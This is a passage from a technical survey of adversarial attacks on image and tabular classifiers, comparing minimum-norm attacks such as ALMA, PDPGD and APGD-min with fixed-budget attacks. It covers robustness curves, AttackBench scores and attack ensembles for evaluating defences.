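ALMA needs only a distance with a usable gradient, so it also works where projection would be difficult. Rony and colleagues tried it with CIEDE2000, a measure of perceived colour difference, and LPIPS, which compares images by their features inside a neural network. With CIEDE2000, ALMA beat a Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to the same distance on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With LPIPS, they write that the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack was equal or better on both datasets, but their table supports this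 only for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ALMA's distance was about half that of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### PDPGD: two players and a proximal step

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the choice of weight as a game. One player changes the perturbation to minimise

λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ · log(1 + e^lead)

The other player sets the two weights, which add up to 1. It raises λ₂ while the label is still correct and lowers it after the attack succeeds. The ratio λ₂/λ₁ has the same role as c.

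The loss is a smoothed margin without a clip. In the five-pixel example, its minimum lies on the boundary only if the ratio is exactly 0.5, a value that a fixed weight would almost certainly miss. But the second player reacts to the actual label, so it soon lowers a ratio that is too high or raises one that is too low. The changing weight therefore serves the same purpose as the clip in the Carlini–Wagner loss.

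The simpler version, PDGD, takes gradient steps on the whole sum. Such steps work poorly for norms that aren't smooth, as Carlini and Wagner found with l∞. PDPGD takes a gradient step on the loss alone, then applies a proximal step, which finds the perturbation that best balances a smaller norm against closeness to the current perturbation.

Under l∞, the proximal step reduces the largest changes to a common size. For example, a step of strength 0.175 turns (0.375, −0.25, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125) into (0.225, −0.225, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125), and the two reductions add up to that strength. Because the step shrinks both large changes at once, PDPGD needs no equivalent of the threshold τ in the Carlini–Wagner l∞ attack. Under l1 the step moves every change towards zero, as in the elastic-net attack, and under l0 it sets the small changes to zero and keeps the rest.

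Matyasko and Chau used 500 steps per run and reported better results than the leading attacks of the time under all four norms, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

### APGD-min: a fixed-budget attack without a fixed budget

A user can turn any fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack by running it repeatedly with different budgets. In the ALMA experiments, a binary search over ε with targeted APGD gave the smallest l2 distances on ImageNet, 0.34, but it took about 6,100 forward passes per image. APGD-min, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in July 2026, changes the budget within a single run:

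1. Set the initial radius ε to a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, using the dual norm of the gradient.
2. Take an APGD step and project the result onto the region of radius ε.
3. If the image is adversarial, record its perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and shrink ε towards the size of the smallest success.
4. If the image is not adversarial, increase ε.
5. Multiply the step size by the new radius divided by the old one.

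The rate of change of ε follows a cosine decay, as in FMN. Step 5 is necessary because APGD sets its step size in proportion to ε, and a step that suits ε = 0.5 would be far too large at ε = 0.05.

When APGD restarts at a checkpoint, it uses the perturbation with the highest loss. If the radius varies, that would usually be a large perturbation from early in the run, so APGD-min restarts from the best adversarial example instead.

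For l2 and l∞, APGD is otherwise unchanged. The l1 version keeps the sparse steps of l1-APGD, uses no momentum, and projects exactly onto the intersection of the l1 ball and the pixel box. In the five-pixel example, the initial l1 estimate of 0.67 is too small. If each failure raised ε by 5%, the radius would pass the true distance of 0.75 after three increases. The best perturbation at that radius is (0.5, −0.27, 0, 0, 0), which changes the label. Later reductions in ε would bring the perturbation closer to (0.5, −0.25, 0, 0, 0).

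APGD-min can use the cross-entropy or DLR loss. Both losses still push the perturbation to the edge of the allowed region, but APGD-min shrinks that region after each success.

The cross-entropy and DLR losses complement each other. Scionis and colleagues used 17 networks to choose combinations of attacks that find the smallest perturbations for a given number of forward and backward passes. With 12,000 passes, the combinations for l1, l2 and l∞ all included both the cross-entropy and DLR versions of APGD-min. APGD-min received 75% of the passes under l1 and about 63% under l∞, but only 24% under l2, where PDGD received about half. The DLR version received more passes than the cross-entropy version under l∞ but fewer under l1.

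### When the input has to obey other rules

FMN and APGD-min rely on projections, which are easy to compute for a norm limit and a pixel box. Other kinds of data have rules that are harder to enforce. In a loan application, for instance, the debt-to-income ratio must match the debt and the income, so a simple check would reject a record if an attack changed only one of these numbers.

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write such rules as g_j(x + δ) ≤ b_j, where each g_j can be any differentiable function. There is no simple formula for the nearest allowed input for a general g_j, so they use an augmented Lagrangian. Each rule has its own multiplier and penalty weight, as does the requirement that the classifier be wrong. The attack alternates between a gradient step on the perturbation and an update of the multipliers, which rise for violated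 conditions and can fall to zero for the others. At regular intervals, it also raises the penalty weights of conditions that are still violated, up to about 10,000.

The multipliers interact if we also require that the total brightness of the five-pixel image not rise. The usual l2 solution, w/8, raises it by 0.5. The smallest perturbation that meets both constraints is about (0.34, −0.44, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03), with length 0.56 instead of 0.5. If the objective contains half the squared length, as in the paper, the multiplier for misclassification rises from 0.125 to 0.156, and the multiplier for brightness is 0.125. An attacker could solve this linear case by projection, but the same multiplier updates apply to constraints on ratios and products.

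Nishad and colleagues tested the attack on loan applications (LCLD), network traffic (IDS), medical devices (IoMT) and two water systems (SWaT and WADI). They compared it with PGD, which does not account for the rules, and MoEvA2, an evolutionary search that does. An attack succeeded only if it changed the classification, satisfied every rule and kept the l2 size of the perturbation to at most 0.4.

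| Dataset | PGD, 300 steps | MoEvA2, 300 steps | Multiplier attack, 300 steps | MoEvA2, 625 steps | Multiplier attack, 625 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.0% | 19.4% | 45.2% | 69.4% | 56.6% |
| IDS | 2.2% | 63.4% | 83.8% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| IoMT | 12.6% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| SWaT | 32.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| WADI | 1.0% | 3.8% | 25.6% | 28.0% | 28.8% |

In the 625-step runs, MoEvA2 also had a population ten times as large. It then beat the multiplier attack clearly on loan applications and slightly on network traffic, but each step took at least six times as long. The multiplier attack is therefore better when computation is limited, though it can miss solutions that a broader search finds.

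The water systems are a weaker test of the method because their rules were linear relations that the researchers estimated from normal sensor readings, and projecting onto a linear rule is easy.

A second version of the attack looks for one perturbation that works on many inputs. Nishad and colleagues fitted this perturbation to 400 examples per dataset and tested it on 3,000 others. It succeeded on 75.4% of the medical-device records, compared with 35.1% for ConAML, an earlier attack that handles only linear rules. On loan applications it succeeded on 2.9%, while ConAML failed on all of them. A single change rarely works for many applicants, because the same rules allow different changes for each of them.

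## Comparing attacks that answer different questions

PGD gives a success rate at one budget ε, while the Carlini–Wagner attack gives a distance for each image. We have to convert one result into the other before we can tell which attack is stronger.

### The original comparison

Carlini and Wagner made this conversion in 2016. Under l∞, they compared their attack with iterative gradient sign, which is PGD without the random start. They ran iterative gradient sign with different values of ε, in steps of 1/256, and recorded the smallest ε at which it reached the target class. Both attacks always succeeded, and the table gives their mean l∞ distances for 1,000 test images per dataset.

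| Dataset | Target class | Carlini–Wagner | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MNIST | Random | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST | Hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 |

With random targets, iterative gradient sign needed perturbations about 19% larger than the Carlini–Wagner attack's on MNIST and 8% larger on CIFAR-10. With the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, its perturbations were 15% smaller. "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" nevertheless states that its attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks under every norm and on all three datasets.

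The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the mean distances for random targets were 0.006 and 0.01. The fixed step size may be part of the reason. Each step was 1/256, or about 0.004, so iterative gradient sign covered the whole distance in one or two steps and had little chance to correct its direction.

Carlini and Wagner's largest improvements were under l2 and l0. With the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, their mean l2 distance was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards a linear approximation of the decision boundary. With random targets, their l0 attack changed 13 pixels on average, while the better version of JSMA changed 58. DeepFool and JSMA also try to keep the perturbation small, so these gaps show that Carlini and Wagner had a better optimiser. Under l∞, searching over ε removes much of the apparent gap between the two families.

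### From distances to a curve

Suppose an attack finds l∞ distances of 2, 4, 6, 10 and 28 for five correctly classified images, in units of 1/255. The median is 6 and the mean is 10. At a budget of 8, the attack succeeds on three of the five images, so the success rate is 60% and robust accuracy is 40%.

An attack's median perturbation size and its success rate at a fixed limit only loosely constrain each other. An attack with a median of 6 could succeed on 60%, 80% or 100% of inputs at a limit of 8. If we know only that it succeeds on 60% at that limit, its median could be anything up to 8. If one paper reported the median and another the success rate, a reader couldn't tell whether the two figures described the same attack.

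The mean can even make a worse attack look better. If the attack fails on the last image and we average only the successes, the mean falls from 10 to 5.5. The median stays at 6 if we count the failure as an infinite distance.

A curve of robust accuracy against ε contains all of these figures:

| Budget ε, in 1/255 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

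The curve is flat between these budgets. Its height at a budget of 8 is the robust accuracy that a fixed-budget evaluation measures, and it drops below 50% at the median distance. Each of the five images adds one-fifth to the height until ε reaches that image's distance, so the area under the curve is the mean distance.

A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve from one run, while PGD gives one point per run.

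Which of two networks is more robust can also depend on the budget. If a second network had a distance of 7 for all five images, its robust accuracy would be 100% at a budget of 6, compared with 40% for the first network. At a budget of 8, the second network's robust accuracy would fall to 0%, while the first network's would still be 40%.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing measurements at a single perturbation budget with robustness curves. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that the choice of budget can heavily bias rankings and recommended the curves as the standard tool. It also warned that they take a lot of computation for large datasets, because they require strong attacks that find nearly minimal perturbations.

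Reducing the curve to its mean can hide a trade-off, as in this example from certified robustness. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and calculates a radius within which no perturbation can change the majority vote. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), combining three training changes raised the average radius from 0.486 to 0.564 but lowered accuracy at radius zero from 81.3% to 76.6%. Although these radii are guarantees rather than distances found by an attack, averaging has the same drawback for both.

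### AttackBench: equal computation for every attack

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared the two families using robustness curves. They ran 102 implementations of untargeted attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 gradient steps.

A wrapper around the network counts the passes and saves the closest adversarial image, even if the attack later returns a worse one. Once the attack has used all its passes, it receives only correct predictions and zero gradients from the wrapper, so it can make no further progress.

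Fixed-budget attacks have to share the 2,000 passes between ten values of ε, so PGD gets about 100 steps at each value. Under l∞, the search starts at 1/255 and doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until it has a range that contains the distance. It then bisects that range. The Carlini–Wagner attack has to fit its search for c into the same 2,000 passes, roughly a ninetieth of the computation that Carlini's default settings allow.

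The score compares an attack's curve with the best curve known for the network:

score = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A\*)

Here ρ₀ is the accuracy on unaltered images, and A is the area under the attack's curve. A\* is the area under the curve that uses the smallest distance any tested attack found for each image. Both areas cover budgets up to ε₀, where the A\* curve reaches zero. An attack scores 100% if it matches the smallest distance on every image and 0% if it never succeeds within ε₀.

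If the five distances above are the best known, then ε₀ is 28 and A\* is 10. An attack whose perturbations are all 20% too large has an area of 10.88, since the last image counts as 28, and still scores 95%. An attack that matches the other distances but fails on the first image scores only 71%, while one that fails only on the last image scores 100%. Failing on an easy image therefore lowers the score a lot, and attacks with similar high scores can differ noticeably in distance.

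The table shows the average scores of each attack's best implementation on the five CIFAR-10 networks. σ-zero is a gradient-based attack for l0, and APGD-t is APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn.

| Norm | Highest-scoring attack | APGD | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero, 98% | Not tested | 67% | Not tested |
| l1 | PDPGD, 93% | 91% | 59% | No version |
| l2 | DDN, 93% | 93% | 83% | 82% |
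| l∞ | APGD-t, 98% | 97% | 93% | 63% |

Carlini–Wagner and PGD perform almost equally under l2, but PGD does much better under l∞. The elastic-net attack scored about 70% under l1. APGD does well on every norm Cinà and colleagues tested it with, although it was designed for a fixed budget. How well an attack searches within a budget seems to matter more than whether it minimises distance directly.

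The Carlini–Wagner results vary a lot with the network and the implementation. Under l2, the best implementation scored 96% on an undefended network but 58% on a network with a certified defence. The attack's average score ranged from 65% to 82% depending on the library. Under l∞, one version scored 95% on one defended network and less than 1% on another. It eventually fooled both networks on every image, so its perturbations on the second must have been far too large.

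### What the code contributes to a ranking

Some differences in AttackBench come from software settings. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs APGD from five random starts by default, while the original code uses one. The extra starts used up the allowed passes through the model before the search reached smaller perturbation budgets, and the l1 score fell from 91% to 26%.

Cinà and colleagues also found bugs that make attacks crash. Torchattacks' DeepFool can fail when processing a batch of images, and Foolbox's l0 version of FMN can fail during projection. The original code for the BB attack crashes if any starting image is still correctly classified.

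On ImageNet, the original APGD code, which used cross-entropy, scored 36% under l2 and 39% under l∞. The version in Adversarial Library (AdvLib), which used DLR, scored 96% and 97%. The choice of loss alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap, because on CIFAR-10 under l∞ the original code scored slightly higher than AdvLib.

Some of the low scores also look wrong. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, Torchattacks' l2 version of APGD used one forward pass and no gradients. Its recorded success rate was 5.2%, presumably from images that the network already misclassified. By definition its score should be close to zero, but the table gives 66.2%. Scores for attacks that often fail are therefore hard to trust, though this matters less for the leading attacks, which succeeded on almost every image.

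### How far rankings depend on the setting

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, took known attacks apart and recombined their components. They varied six choices:

- four losses
- three saliency maps, which are rules for weighting the gradient
- three norms
- random start or not
- the tanh change of variables or not
- four optimisers

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. Sheatsley and colleagues tested them on seven datasets of images, phishing websites, network traffic and malware.

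Sheatsley and colleagues use as their reference the lowest accuracy that any single attack achieves at each budget, and they rank attacks by the area between each attack's accuracy curve and this reference curve. AttackBench's reference is stricter because it takes the best attack separately for each image. If one attack breaks only images 1 and 2 at some budget and another breaks only images 3 and 4 at the same budget, two images are broken under Sheatsley and colleagues' reference and four under AttackBench's.

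The same study also ranked attacks by a more traditional measure, the budget needed to push accuracy below 1%. On MNIST, Carlini–Wagner ranked 69th of 192 attacks under l2, and the best attack needed only half as large a budget. PGD ranked 49th under l∞. DeepFool and FAB reduced accuracy steeply at very small budgets but never pushed it below 1%, so both counted as complete failures by this measure. They would have ranked near the top by success rate at a small budget.

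Rankings by area were fairly stable within a norm but not between norms, and rankings on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to any other dataset. On MNIST under l2, the ten best attacks on an undefended network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. An attack's rank on undefended networks can therefore be a poor guide to its strength against a defence.

How the losses compared also depended on the setting. Without a saliency map, cross-entropy beat the Carlini–Wagner loss in about 52% of comparisons on ordinary networks and 83% on adversarially trained ones. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy works well on adversarially trained networks because those networks were trained with it. Their version of the Carlini–Wagner loss includes the distance penalty, so this result does not contradict the earlier comparison in which the plain margin was usually stronger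 than cross-entropy.

The evidence is more consistent against the tanh change of variables, which was worse in all 86 statistically significant comparisons. Carlini and Wagner had found little difference between tanh and projection in their own tests, so there seems to be little reason to use tanh in new attacks.

### Ensembles that cover the whole curve

No single attack in AttackBench matched the best curve everywhere, so combining attacks may help. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, using 17 defended networks to choose the ensembles and another 13 to test them.

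The selection method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds passes where they raise the average AttackBench score most per extra pass. It can also use passes for random restarts or targeting particular wrong classes. Even a very good attack adds little if it finds the same perturbations as the attacks already selected. DDN had the highest l2 score in AttackBench, but none of the l2 ensembles includes it.

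For l1, l2 and l∞, the largest ensembles (12,000 passes) combine the cross-entropy and DLR versions of APGD-min with two other attacks. The original Carlini–Wagner attack was not among the candidates.

Scionis and colleagues compared these ensembles with AutoAttack, which tests one budget at a time. They estimated AutoAttack's whole curve by running it at ten budgets and joining the results with straight lines. The standard budgets for l1, l2 and l∞ are 12, 0.5 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table covers the 13 test networks. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

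| Norm | Average score, AutoAttack | Average score, ensemble | Ensemble at least as good on the whole curve | Ensemble at least as strong at the standard budget | Ensemble's robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

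For l∞, the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack on most networks when we compare whole curves, but AutoAttack is slightly stronger at the standard budget. This is not surprising, because Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles to do well over the whole curve.

The whole-curve comparison may also slightly understate AutoAttack's strength. Where the true curve bends upwards, a straight line between two measured points lies above it and makes the attack look weaker. The l2 result doesn't depend on this, because the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack at the standard budget on every test network.

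At the standard l∞ budget, AutoAttack needed between 192 and 6,691 passes on the test networks, while the largest ensemble needed up to 12,000. Repeating AutoAttack at ten budgets removes much of this advantage.

### Defences change places along the curve

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences with AutoAttack at different budgets. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and under l∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Some of these moves may mean little, because networks can have such similar accuracies at very small or very large budgets that a small difference changes the order.

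One reversal is clearly larger than that. At the standard l2 budget, a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues had 70.3% robust accuracy and one by Maini and colleagues had 58.9%. At larger budgets, the Maini network overtook the Wang network, and the area under the Maini network's curve was slightly larger. Under l∞, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of networks change order beyond the standard budget, so the usual l∞ ranking may be more stable than the l2 one.

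Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing an ε by dividing the area under each network's curve by the area under a reference curve, which uses the largest distance that any network achieved for each image. The area under a curve is the mean distance, so this index is a ratio of two means, and two networks can have the same index even if one is more robust to small perturbations and the other to large ones. They acknowledge that the area doesn't show where on the curve a network is robust.

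The choice of norm can matter more than the budget. One network by Gowal and colleagues ranked first of 20 under l∞ and 16th under l2. A network trained against l1 attacks ranked among the top three under l0, l1 and l2 but 16th under l∞.

Comparing curves can also save computation when testing a new defence against an established one. More passes can lower a measured curve but cannot raise it. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 passes is below the established defence's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues reject the new defence without running the remaining passes. The new defence might still be the more robust of the two, because a stronger attack might also lower the established defence's curve.

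### When to fix the budget and when to measure distance

A fixed budget works well for testing a claim such as "this network resists l∞ changes of up to 8/255". Any perturbation within that budget that causes an error disproves the claim, so the attack doesn't need to find a smaller one. RobustBench tests every network with AutoAttack and the same budgets, which makes its entries easy to compare.

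A fixed perturbation budget also suits adversarial training, which replaces each batch of training images with adversarial versions and so has to run the attack again for every batch. A short PGD run provides high-loss perturbations within the budget that the network should resist. Training doesn't need the exact distance to the decision boundary, and finding it would use computation that could go into more training.

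Distances are more useful when there is no good reason to choose a particular ε. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* showed that suitable budgets depend on the data, so a standard value for small photographs may be uninformative for medical images or network traffic. Distances also help answer questions about the neural network itself, such as how close its decision boundary is to typical images or which images are easiest to attack.

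A curve can also reveal a broken attack. Robust accuracy of 60% at one budget could mean that the defence works or that the attack fails. But with an l∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the network must give all of them the same label. If robust accuracy is still 60% on a dataset with ten equally common classes, the attack has failed. Running PGD at several budgets can reveal this too.

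Newer minimum-norm attacks usually find smaller perturbations than the original Carlini–Wagner attack with the same number of passes. The original attack is not the obvious default for either goal today, but it is still useful for reaching a particular confidence margin κ or reproducing older results with the original settings.

All the attacks in the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues rely on gradients, so defences that hide or distort gradients need another kind of test. AutoAttack may find errors that these ensembles miss, because it includes Square, which uses only the network's outputs.

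When an important claim concerns a single budget ε, it helps to use both approaches. A minimum-norm ensemble gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, and a fixed-budget ensemble separately tests the figure at ε. An image should count as robust at ε only if neither ensemble finds an adversarial example within that budget.
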